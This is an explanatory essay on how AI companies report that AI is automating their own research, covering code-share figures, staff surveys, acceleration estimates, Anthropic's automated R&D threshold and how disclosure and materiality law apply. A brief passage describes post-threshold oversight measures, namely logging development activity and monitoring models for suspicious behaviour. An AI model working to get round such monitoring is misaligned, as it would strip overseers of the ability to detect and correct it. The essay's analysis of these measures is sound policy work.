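# Should Claims That AI Is Automating Its Own Development Be Held to Disclosure Standards?

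## What AI companies say about AI building AI

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do work that goes into building better AI systems, from writing code to choosing experiments. The companies that make the most capable models already do this, and they describe it in blog posts, on earnings calls, in safety reports and, since October 2026, in the prospectus for a stock market listing. Some of their statements are counts of lines in a code repository, some are reports of what staff think, and some are forecasts. Whether a company should be held accountable for such a statement, as it is for a revenue figure, depends first on which kind it is.

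*When AI builds itself*, an essay published in early June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, divides the work of building a large model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, reading the results, choosing what to try next). Anthropic says Claude can carry out a well-specified experiment as well as a skilled person or better, but that large gaps remain when it has to choose the goals. *Research acceleration* (2026), from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gives a finer breakdown. It sorts the work that OpenAI's researchers hand to coding agents, which are programs that write and run code on their own, sometimes for hours, into six phases drawn up by the research group Epoch AI: deciding, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. In January 2026, most of this work was research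 and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, with noticeable growth in technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still "a minimal fraction" of what the agents produced. A single percentage for all automated work would not show that a company had automated most of its coding but few of its research decisions.

Recursive self-improvement is the end point at which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) traces the idea to 1966, when the mathematician I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" once machines could design better machines. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims to have reached this point. Anthropic wrote in June, "We are not there yet," and OpenAI wrote in September that people still set its research priorities,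 judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

Readers still confuse accelerated progress with recursive self-improvement. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic warned in an amended prospectus that it might soon meet a threshold for accelerated progress. IT之家, a Chinese technology news outlet, reported this under the headline *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), or "Anthropic warns: AI recursive self-improvement is close at hand." But the passage it translated is about the speed of progress, which could double while people still make every important decision. In the same filing, Anthropic wrote that it did not intend to let Claude design frontier models on its own without effective human oversight.

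### Seven kinds of claim

Public statements about AI research automation fall into seven types: the share of code that AI writes, output per engineer, staff estimates of uplift, acceleration, whether AI has reached an automation threshold, target dates for automated researchers, and the claim that a model helped build itself.

The share of code written by AI is the measure companies have cited longest. On Alphabet's earnings call of October 29, 2024, chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of new code at Google, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Satya Nadella of Microsoft gave a figure of 20 to 30 percent for his company in April 2025, though at a developer conference and not on an earnings call. Anthropic reported a far higher share, writing that as of May 2026 Claude was the author of "more than 80% of the code we merge" into the company's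 codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic explained in a footnote that the figure of 90 percent or more its leaders had been giving included scripts and experimental code, whereas the 80 percent covers only lines merged to production. When Anthropic published its prospectus in October, LeMagIT used the larger number in its headline, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026).

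The best-known figure for output per engineer comes from an essay in which Anthropic reports that, in the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer "was merging 8× as much code per day as they were in ..." The essay's opening gives the same multiple per quarter instead of per day, and against a baseline of 2021 to 2025. Anthropic adds that eightfold is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since lines of code measure quantity, not quality. OpenAI publishes a related figure that measures effort instead of output. As of mid-August 2026, its research organization used "3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labor." eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly reads this as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not of how many researchers the agents could replace.

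Uplift is how much more a worker produces with AI help than without it, and the easiest way to estimate it is to survey workers. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent reported "around 4x as much output" with the model Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have been doing anyway. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. It noted that many respondents may not have thought hard about the question, and that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had found that developers can overestimate their own gains. METR (2026) had already objected in May to the use of a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, citing, among other things, the sample size, the coarseness of the questions and their framing.

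Acceleration is how many times faster a company's models improve than in a stated earlier period. It differs from uplift, as staff can produce twice as much while the models improve at much less than twice the speed. Computing power and human review also limit the pace, and Anthropic reports that code review has already become a bottleneck. In August 2026 the company publicly reported that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this phrase with a less certain private version of the same report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the October pace was about double that of March 2024 to October 2025, for well-specified tasks. Reporting this finding, AP (2026) wrote that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly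 as it was a year ago", and its opening sentence omitted the limit to well-specified tasks.

Some developers' safety policies name an automation threshold, a level of AI research automation at which the company plans extra measures, so a company can state whether it has met its threshold. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote in a second amendment to its prospectus that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". Zinner (2026) quotes the passage in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* and found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom. Eight days earlier, the wording had been that the company "may imminently meet" the definition, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. On November 9, Anthropic had published a safety document for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it did not consider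 that model to have met the threshold. Zinner points out that this is compatible with the November 10 amendment, because the safety document is about a single model and the amendment is about where the company expects its research to go.

OpenAI has set target dates for automating research and says it has met the first. In October 2025 Sam Altman, its chief executive, said on a livestream that the company was on course to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and, by 2028, a "legitimate AI researcher" that could work without people (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*). On September 6, 2026 OpenAI declared the first goal reached, "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that handles clearly specified research tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few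 days. Fortune (2026) reported the success as one by the company's own metrics. OpenAI had set the target, defined it and measured the result, and it named no success rate that would count as a pass. It did report fairly frankly that over the previous six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention. That is consistent with "under human direction", but less so with what many people would take an automated intern to be. The target date for the second goal is now March 2028.

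The claim that a model helped build itself is the loosest of the seven. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as its first model "that was instrumental in creating itself." Futurism's *Creation Myth* points to a plainer account later in the announcement, which says the team used early versions to debug the model's training and manage its deployment. Those are real contributions, and software teams have long used their own tools to build the next version. Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026) quotes the same announcement as saying that many OpenAI researchers found their job "fundamentally different from what it was just two months ago". A June 2026 statement, in which OpenAI reported "early signs" of recursive self-improvement, is vaguer still. gentic.news, a news site working from a post on X, noted that the company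 had named no system, metric or timeline.

### How Anthropic defines its threshold

Of all these claims, the one about threshold status rests on the most exact definition, which is public. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. Either of two conditions meets the threshold for automated research and development. One is a model that could fully substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", the condition the November filing invoked.

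Dramatic acceleration means, roughly, two years of baseline progress in one year, with AI as a substantial cause. To meet the full test, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress in the overall capabilities of AI at double both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has actually seen without them over at least three model generations. It must be plausible that the doubling is substantially attributable to the automation of research or engineering, rather than to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. It must also seem likely that the trend, if it continued, would bring still greater acceleration.

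Progress compounds, so doubling its rate means squaring the yearly multiple. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a baseline year, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". At double the rate, a single year would have to deliver what two baseline years deliver, which is 9 × 9, or about 81-fold.

An earlier wording, in version 3.0 from February 2026, was easier to misread. Anthropic described AI that would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic chose the first meaning. Under the productivity reading, the fourfold median in the March staff poll, taken at face value, would have put the company well past the threshold before the summer.

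The present wording still leaves room for judgment. Anthropic only has to expect the doubling, so a forecast can satisfy the test before any measurement does. Its November determination rested on future models and the company's overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Anthropic also needs only to find it plausible that AI played a substantial role in the doubling, which is much easier than showing that it did. Well-informed people have disagreed about whether the threshold has been crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed it by July 15, although Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned toward thinking they had not. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from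 the October assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra is on METR's staff but was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted evidence.

When the threshold is met, Anthropic's own policy requires it to complete ambitious security research projects and to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development activity and uses AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behavior by people or models. Anthropic must also run systematic alignment assessments, improve its internal search for ways around its safeguards, and publish risk reports on all of this, subject to review by at least one disinterested outside expert. The policy also sets out stricter measures for the industry as a whole, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

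### Why the errors can run in both directions

The usual worry about corporate claims is exaggeration, and AI companies have a motive to exaggerate here. A company whose AI speeds up its own research can tell investors that its lead will grow, and engineers that they will get more done there than at a rival. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the October prospectus, concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", the company's term for letting AI improve AI, and that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its competitors if it fails to do so. IT之家 also mentions sceptics who see a prospectus as part disclosure and part promotion. Statements addressed to the general public can reach potential investors too. Anthropic (2026) confidentially submitted its draft registration statement on June 1, and by June 5 *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin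 recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) had covered the essay with the eightfold and fourfold figures. The timing doesn't establish a motive, and the essay includes many caveats, but the timing does mean that prospective shareholders were among the readers.

An automation threshold creates the opposite incentive. If a company has promised to take costly measures at a factor of two, reporting a figure just under two lets it postpone them and avoid scrutiny from regulators and the press. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers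 more than "less than two". This doesn't prove that Anthropic understated the number. The company believed its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, and METR agreed with it that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But readers of the public report could not have known that the estimate was so close to two.

The two incentives can act on the same company at once. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus sells investors on the loop but also plays down the danger "quite a lot" so that the company will sound as normal as possible. Some motives concern neither money nor duties. A company that wants governments to act has a reason to describe the trend vividly, and OpenAI argues that it and its competitors "should be required to publicly track" their progress toward recursive self-improvement. Competition can also give a company a reason to withhold details. Anthropic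 redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in the October assessment, and said the redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers." That may well be true, but the redactions also leave outsiders unable to correct any overstatement or understatement.

Honest mistakes also widen the range of claims. Staff can overrate how much AI helps them. Code counts can miss some of what AI wrote, which is one reason Anthropic calls its 80 percent figure conservative. Benchmarks reflect faster research only after it has produced a model, and Anthropic admits in its prospectus that it has previously failed to notice an acceleration until afterward. A rule that targets only deliberate exaggeration would therefore miss much of the problem.

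### Four ways a claim becomes answerable

No American law is specifically about statements that AI is automating its own development, but four bodies of law can apply to them. Which one applies depends mostly on where the company made the statement and who relied on it.

Rule 10b-5 is the general antifraud rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. It forbids false statements of material fact, and omissions that make a statement misleading, in connection with the purchase or sale of any security. A fact is material if it is substantially likely to matter to a reasonable investor's decision. The rule applies to shares of private companies, so it covers a developer that sells stock to venture funds, or arranges for employees to sell theirs, before it goes public. A claim can arise from a statement on an earnings call or in a blog post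 that investors read. Private plaintiffs must prove scienter (intent to deceive or recklessness), that they relied on the statement, and that they lost money as a result. The SEC does not have to prove reliance or loss.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is narrower and much stricter. It applies to a registration statement, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, as it read when it took effect. Buyers who can trace their shares to the offering may sue over a material misstatement or omission without proving intent to deceive. The company has almost no defense beyond showing that the statement was true or immaterial, that the buyer knew the truth, or that something else caused the loss. Directors and underwriters can avoid liability by proving that they investigated with reasonable care. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries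 the standard notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus," so those who signed the statement and sold the shares remain responsible for the sentence about the threshold.

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act protects customers, whether or not they own shares, by banning "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect what they buy or do, even if the company did not intend to mislead them. Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so customers cannot sue under it. The section would most naturally apply to a launch announcement like the one for GPT-5.3-Codex, if a buyer took the phrase "instrumental in creating itself" as a reason to pay for the product.

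Frontier AI laws are the newest route and the only one written with these companies in mind. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework and report on how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. Its penalties cover some false statements. New York has passed a similar act, and the European Union's AI Act places duties on the makers of the largest general-purpose models. These laws are meant to inform regulators and members of the public worried about safety, for whom an understatement is more dangerous than an overstatement. However, the laws correspond only loosely to companies' own policies. Anthropic describes its scaling policy as voluntary and handles SB 53's statutory definitions in separate compliance documents, so concluding that it has met its own threshold does not by itself determine its obligations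 under state law.

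## What the numbers measure

Nobody can judge whether a statement about AI research automation is false under any of these laws without knowing what its number counts. Anthropic published three figures in June 2026, each produced by a different procedure. The first, more than 80 percent of merged code, came from software that labeled lines of code by author. The company got the second, eight times as much code per engineer, by comparing totals across years, and the third, around four times as much output, by asking its staff.

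### The share of code

To calculate how much of its code AI wrote, a company needs a rule for which lines to count and a way to tell whether AI wrote each one. Anthropic uses an automated pipeline to attribute merged lines. Its leaders' figure of 90 percent or more is higher than the 80 percent for merged lines because it also includes scripts and experiments.

Both figures can be right. Suppose a team merges 1,000 lines of code, 800 of them written by Claude, and also produces 1,000 lines of scripts, all written by Claude. Claude then wrote 80 percent of the merged code and 90 percent of all the code. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, points out that the fraction might depend a lot on whether one-off scripts and single terminal commands count.

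The 80 percent is conservative both because of gaps in the pipeline and because the other 20 percent includes auto-generated code that no person typed. If 100 of the 1,000 merged lines were this kind of code, Claude would have written 800 of the remaining 900, or 89 percent.

Even with an exact figure for Claude's share of the code, an investor can't tell how much faster the company works. Suppose an engineer has always written 100 lines a day and now gets another 400 from Claude, so output has risen fivefold. A second engineer used to write 500 lines a day and now writes 100 and leaves 400 to Claude, which saves some time but doesn't change output. Claude's share is 80 percent in both cases. Redwood Research also objects that nobody knows how to convert the share of code into a speedup for engineers, though it thinks the narrower version, which counts only merged lines, has some predictive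 value and might be worth tracking. The rise from low single digits to over 80 percent in about fifteen months shows that Anthropic's engineers changed how they work, but not what the company gained.

### Lines per engineer

Measuring output per engineer doesn't require attributing code to AI or to people. The company divides the lines of code merged in a period by the number of engineers, then compares the result with the figure for an earlier period. The baseline matters as much as the current figure, and Anthropic's eightfold multiple has two baselines, 2021 to 2025 for engineers "on average" and 2024 for the "typical" engineer.

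The change in baseline years affects the ratio, but the June essay's switch from code per quarter to code per day doesn't, as long as people work the same number of days. Anthropic reports that lines per engineer stayed constant from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, so the five-year average must be higher than the 2024 level. If output doubled in 2025, the average would be 1.2 times the 2024 level, and eight times that average would be 9.6 times the 2024 level. Both multiples could round to eight if the rise in 2025 was smaller, and "average" and "typical" may refer to a mean in one place and a median in the other, but a reader can't tell which figure to hold the company to.

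The code-share and output figures are also hard to reconcile. If an engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80 percent of it, the other 20 percent is still 1.6 times what the engineer merged in 2024. Yet Anthropic attributes the rise to engineers directing and reviewing code instead of typing it. Most likely, much of the 20 percent is auto-generated or is Claude's work that the pipeline missed, and Claude's true share is well above 80 percent.

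Lines of code are a weak measure, as Anthropic concedes. The company says it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write, which removes one motive for padding. It reports that its staff don't fully agree about the quality of Claude's code, but that many believe it was still worse than human code in late 2025 and had roughly caught up by the time of the essay. If they are right, some of the earlier growth in volume came from worse code.

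A change in the mix of staff can also change output per engineer. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of its own workforce, found that junior technical positions make up a smaller share of the company's hiring than before. If senior engineers merge more code than junior ones, this shift would raise output per engineer even if nobody worked faster. To account for this, the study follows the same employees over time, and their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This is better evidence than a ratio of company averages, although people may adopt a tool just when they have work that suits it.

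Anthropic's prospectus, as amended on November 2, reportedly puts code per engineer at more than 45 times the 2024 average. Some of the gap between 8 and 45 may be real growth. The June figure covers April to June, whereas the amendment, as Rijo explains, extended the company's accounts to September 30. Neely (2026), in *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)*, cites the October prospectus as reporting that internal use of Claude, valued at list prices, grew more than 250 times between January and September.

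Still, a 5.6-fold increase, from 8 to 45, is large for one quarter, and a change of method could have contributed. A mean can be far above a median when a few engineers direct large numbers of agents, and including experimental code would also raise the total. The multiple alone doesn't show how much each of these contributed, so anyone who cites the two figures as a trend is assuming that Anthropic used the same formula both times. It also matters which version of the prospectus a quoted figure comes from, since Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on November 17.

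Figures for agent activity do not measure output. Wilmers and colleagues report that by August, interactive AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. OpenAI's figure for the same month was 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The two ratios are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's is for its research organization and Anthropic's is for interactive agents across the company. Both also count the time agents spend on dead ends. Neely makes a similar point about spending, arguing that usage alone shows little and that the number worth tracking is the cost per unit of useful output.

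### Asking the staff

The fourfold figure is the median answer from the March poll, whose respondents had to imagine working without AI, which many of them had long since stopped doing. The median also does not show how widely the answers varied. In an earlier survey of 16 staff about Claude Opus 4.6, the model Anthropic released in February 2026, estimates of the productivity gain ran from 30 to 700 percent, with a median of 100 and a mean of 152. The company could accurately have reported that output had doubled, using the median, or that it had risen to about two and a half times its previous level, using the mean.

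In 2025, METR tested whether developers can judge how AI affects their speed. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced developers, who completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI tools. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Before starting, they predicted that AI would cut their completion time by 24 percent, and after finishing, they estimated that it had cut it by 20 percent. The tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent longer.

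This result is out of date as a measure of what AI can do. It concerns models from early 2025 and people who knew their code unusually well. It is still good evidence that a sincere and skilled developer can badly misjudge their own speed. But it can't be used to correct the estimates of Anthropic's researchers in 2026, because nobody knows whether they overestimated by the same margin or by much less.

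METR later repeated the experiment with newer tools, and its February 2026 estimates leaned the other way (METR 2026). Developers from the original study took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Newly recruited developers took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero. METR warned that the true speedup could be much higher among the developers and tasks that had dropped out of the experiment. Developers who expect a task to be miserable without AI have good reason to keep it out of an experiment that decides at random whether they can use AI. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, a blog post on the change, quotes METR's view that developers were probably getting more of a speedup by early 2026, but that its data were "only very weak evidence for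 the size of this increase."

The most rigorous method becomes harder to use as AI becomes more useful, because fewer people will agree to work without it. Task times are also less meaningful when a developer starts several agents and does something else while they run. METR has said that it is redesigning the study.

In May 2026 METR (2026) also published a survey that asked separately how much faster people worked with AI and how much more value they produced. It called surveys flawed but useful, and said their most severe problem was that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. Anthropic's essay shows why speed and value need separate questions. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of software errors, work that the supervising engineer estimated would have taken a person four years. That is an enormous gain in speed, but Anthropic lists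 the fixes among work that wouldn't otherwise have happened, so the company gained whatever the fixes were worth rather than four years of saved salary. The March poll avoided some of this difficulty by leaving out such extra projects.

### A survey that could hardly have come out badly

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a staff survey to argue that its AI was not yet close to automating research. Opus 4.6 had scored near the top of most of the company's automated tests, so those tests could no longer rule out that it was close. The argument therefore rested mainly on the answers of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines the questionnaire in detail.

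The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could be a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)." That answer covered estimates of both 1 percent and 45 percent, so even if every employee had chosen it, the risk could still have been substantial.

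The survey's wording may have nudged people toward that answer. The introduction described the survey as one of the main inputs for ruling a higher safety level in or out, and the heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Five of the 16 still gave a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five and later reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR had only summaries of these follow-ups but saw no reason to think they put strong pressure on anyone. But it objected that Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk, and that people may feel more pressure to give a low-risk answer in a conversation than on a form.

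One of the five never answered directly. METR wrote that an accurate summary would have said so and reported that fifteen participants put the chance below 50 percent after follow-up. METR treated the miscount as a significant issue in its original review, but dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, based on other evidence that included its own tests of the model and months of public use without credible reports of such automation. For future surveys, it recommended more respondents, neutral wording, and either adding a "<1%" option or letting respondents enter any percentage. It also suggested tracking algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs, which don't depend on respondents' impressions.

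The flaws in this survey tended to make the model look weaker than it was, but productivity polls are known to overstate how much AI helps. A regulator therefore can't discount every staff survey as inflated.

### Why the whole speeds up less than the parts

Suppose that every employee answered perfectly. The company as a whole would still speed up by less than its fastest tasks. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that Anthropic applies to itself in its June essay, gives the relation. If a fraction *f* of the original working time goes *s* times faster and the rest is unchanged, then

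overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If half the work goes eight times faster, the whole goes 1 / (0.5 + 0.0625), or about 1.8 times faster. Even if that half took no time at all, the whole would go only twice as fast, because the other half would still take as long as before. If 90% of the work goes eight times faster, the whole goes about 4.7 times faster.

On a podcast in February 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that coding models were giving a total speedup of perhaps 15 to 20 percent. The median gain in the staff survey on Opus 4.6, from about the same time, was 100 percent. Under Amdahl's law, both figures could be right if the doubling applied to roughly 30 percent of the work that goes into a model. One of them could also be wrong.

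The slower parts of Anthropic's work are mostly those that need human attention, such as code review. The company says its staff now generate far more ideas and projects than it can pursue. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

Judgment is another limit, and some of Anthropic's most striking figures don't measure it. In one test, Anthropic asks each new Claude model to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. The company sets the goal and the scoring in advance. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns in a footnote that the multiple depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved and isn't a real-world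 training speedup.

Another test came closer to measuring judgment. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had gone down an unproductive path, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's move had been strong, and there the models' suggestions came out ahead only about 20 percent of the time. The improvement between models is informative, but the scores themselves depend almost entirely on which moments the company picked, so the 64 percent doesn't show that AI is better than researchers at choosing experiments.

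Computing power also limits overall progress. Staff who design experiments four times as fast still have to wait for chips to run them on. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, it estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take about ten times the uplift it had observed, which on the poll's figure means roughly fortyfold. In a simple economic model, progress is proportional to *L*^β × *C*^(1−β), where *L* is research labor, *C* is computing power and β is the weight of labor. If *L* rises fourfold and *C* stays the same, progress rises by a factor of 4^β. With β at 0.5, progress doubles. For a doubling to require fortyfold labor, β has to be about 0.19, and then a fourfold gain in labor speeds up progress only 1.3 times. The same poll result could therefore mean that Anthropic had doubled its pace or made a much smaller gain, depending on β, which nobody has measured well.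 METR's autumn estimate of acceleration avoids this conversion from labor to progress, because it concerns how fast the models themselves improved.

A serious objection to using Amdahl's law this way is that it assumes a fixed mix of work, and companies change the mix. They can move people from coding to review, automate part of the review, or run many cheap experiments instead of relying on a researcher's instinct for the right one. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI is incremental and that large parts of it can be automated even if Claude never acquires good research taste. Over a year or two, a company that reorganizes around its agents could do considerably better than the formula predicts from speeding up today's tasks.

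### What a checkable number must state

Companies have long reported figures that no accounting standard defines, such as monthly active users, sales per square foot and employee turnover. In January 2020 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued *Commission Guidance on Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, which covers these key performance indicators when they appear in the section of a filing where management explains the company's results. The guidance interprets existing rules rather than creating new ones, and it wasn't written for blog posts, but the disclosures it lists would suit almost any claim that AI is automating its own development.

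The SEC generally expects a company that reports a metric to define it clearly, explain how it is calculated and why it is useful to investors, and say how management uses it to run the business. The company should also consider whether it needs to disclose the estimates or assumptions behind the metric to keep it from misleading readers. If the method changes between periods, the company should consider disclosing, where material, what changed, why, and how the change affected the figures. It may also need to recalculate earlier figures so that readers can compare them with the new ones.

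Anthropic's footnote on code share comes fairly close to this standard. It defines the 80 percent, explains how it differs from the 90 percent and names two sources of error. The eightfold figure is further from the standard because it has two baselines and isn't identified as a mean or a median. To be checkable, it would have to specify something like the median number of lines merged to production per engineer per working day, comparing the second quarter of 2026 with calendar year 2024 and treating auto-generated code the same way in both periods. A later multiple of 45 would then need either the same definition or a recalculated figure for June. A company that reports lines of code to investors but manages its research by another measure should explain why it doesn't report that measure.

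The guidance also reminds companies to maintain effective controls over how they produce their metrics. For a code-share figure, that would mean testing the attribution pipeline for errors. But the guidance doesn't require a company to show outsiders the code, survey responses or logs, so a company could comply fully and still publish a clear figure that outsiders can't test.

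## Materiality and puffery: which statements the law takes seriously

The securities laws forbid only material misstatements, so a company can publish a clearly defined number that is wrong without breaking them. Courts also excuse puffery, which is praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on, usually because they consider it immaterial. These doctrines determine whether investors can sue over a claim that AI writes 80 percent of a company's code, or that a model helped create itself. Courts apply them before considering what the company knew or what investors lost.

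### What a reasonable investor would want to know

The American definition of materiality comes from a lawsuit over a takeover. In 1969 National Industries bought 34 percent of TSC Industries, placed five of its own people on TSC's ten-member board and then proposed to buy the company's assets. A TSC shareholder sued, saying the document that asked shareholders to approve the deal left out facts about National's control, including that National's president chaired TSC's board. An appeals court agreed, holding that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important.

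In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that test as too easy to meet. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that an omitted fact is material only if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have viewed it as having "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information made available." The fact need not have changed the investor's vote. Marshall feared that a lower standard would lead managers to protect themselves by burying shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information."

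The Court decided the case by looking at the total mix of information available to shareholders. TSC's shareholders had already read that National owned 34 percent of the company and had five people on its board, so the Court could not call the missing job titles obviously important. The Court added that leaving out the stake and the five directors would have made the document materially misleading as a matter of law. The same reasoning can be applied to Anthropic's eightfold figure for code per engineer, which Anthropic published with a warning that it almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. An investor could hardly complain later that lines of code exaggerate productivity. An investor who discovered that Anthropic had miscounted the lines would have a better complaint, because the warning did not cover that.

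*Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988) extended the test to Rule 10b-5 and to events that may never happen. Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger, although its officers had been meeting with Combustion Engineering since 1976. After Combustion bought Basic, shareholders who had sold earlier sued. Basic argued that merger talks cannot be material until the two sides agree on price and structure. The Supreme Court rejected that rule and held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both the probability that it will occur and its "anticipated magnitude", in light of everything else the company does. Merger talks often fail, but being bought is about the most important thing that can happen to a small company, so the talks can be material early.

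The Court also rejected the appeals court's reasoning that once a company denies something, the denial itself makes the truth material. It said a false statement is not enough "if the misrepresented fact is otherwise insignificant." If a developer says that AI wrote 82 percent of its code and the true figure is 80, the statement is false, but investors would probably have no claim.

The Supreme Court has also rejected a statistical cut-off for materiality. Matrixx Initiatives told investors that its cold remedy Zicam, which accounted for about 70 percent of its sales, was "poised for growth", although doctors had told the company about patients who lost their sense of smell after using it. When Dow Jones reported that regulators were looking into the complaints, Matrixx's shares fell from $13.55 to $11.97, or about 12 percent. Matrixx argued that the doctors' reports were immaterial because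 they were too few to be statistically significant. In *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011), the Court disagreed, holding that the materiality of such reports "cannot be reduced to a bright-line rule." WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Rejects "Bright-Line" Materiality Rule in Securities Cases* explains that the decision was unanimous and that materiality depends instead on the source, content and context of the reports.

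Much of the evidence on AI research automation would fail a test of statistical significance. In the survey behind Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, five of 16 employees at first gave a higher answer than "unlikely" when asked whether a model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Sixteen people can't establish how capable a model is, but these employees were in an unusually good position to know. Under *Matrixx*, a company could not dismiss their answers as immaterial merely because there were so few of them. It could still argue that the answers were unimportant in context, since the Court accepted that in many cases reasonable investors would not care about reports of a drug's side effects.

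Accountants have a rule of thumb that an error of less than 5 percent is immaterial. In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), the SEC's staff accepted this as a first step but wrote that relying on it exclusively "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law." A small error can still be material if it masks a change in a trend, hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations, affects compliance with regulations, or concerns a part of the business that management has presented as important. The bulletin gives the staff's views on financial statements and expressly leaves open whether events may be material for non-financial reasons, so it applies to code counts and staff polls only by analogy.

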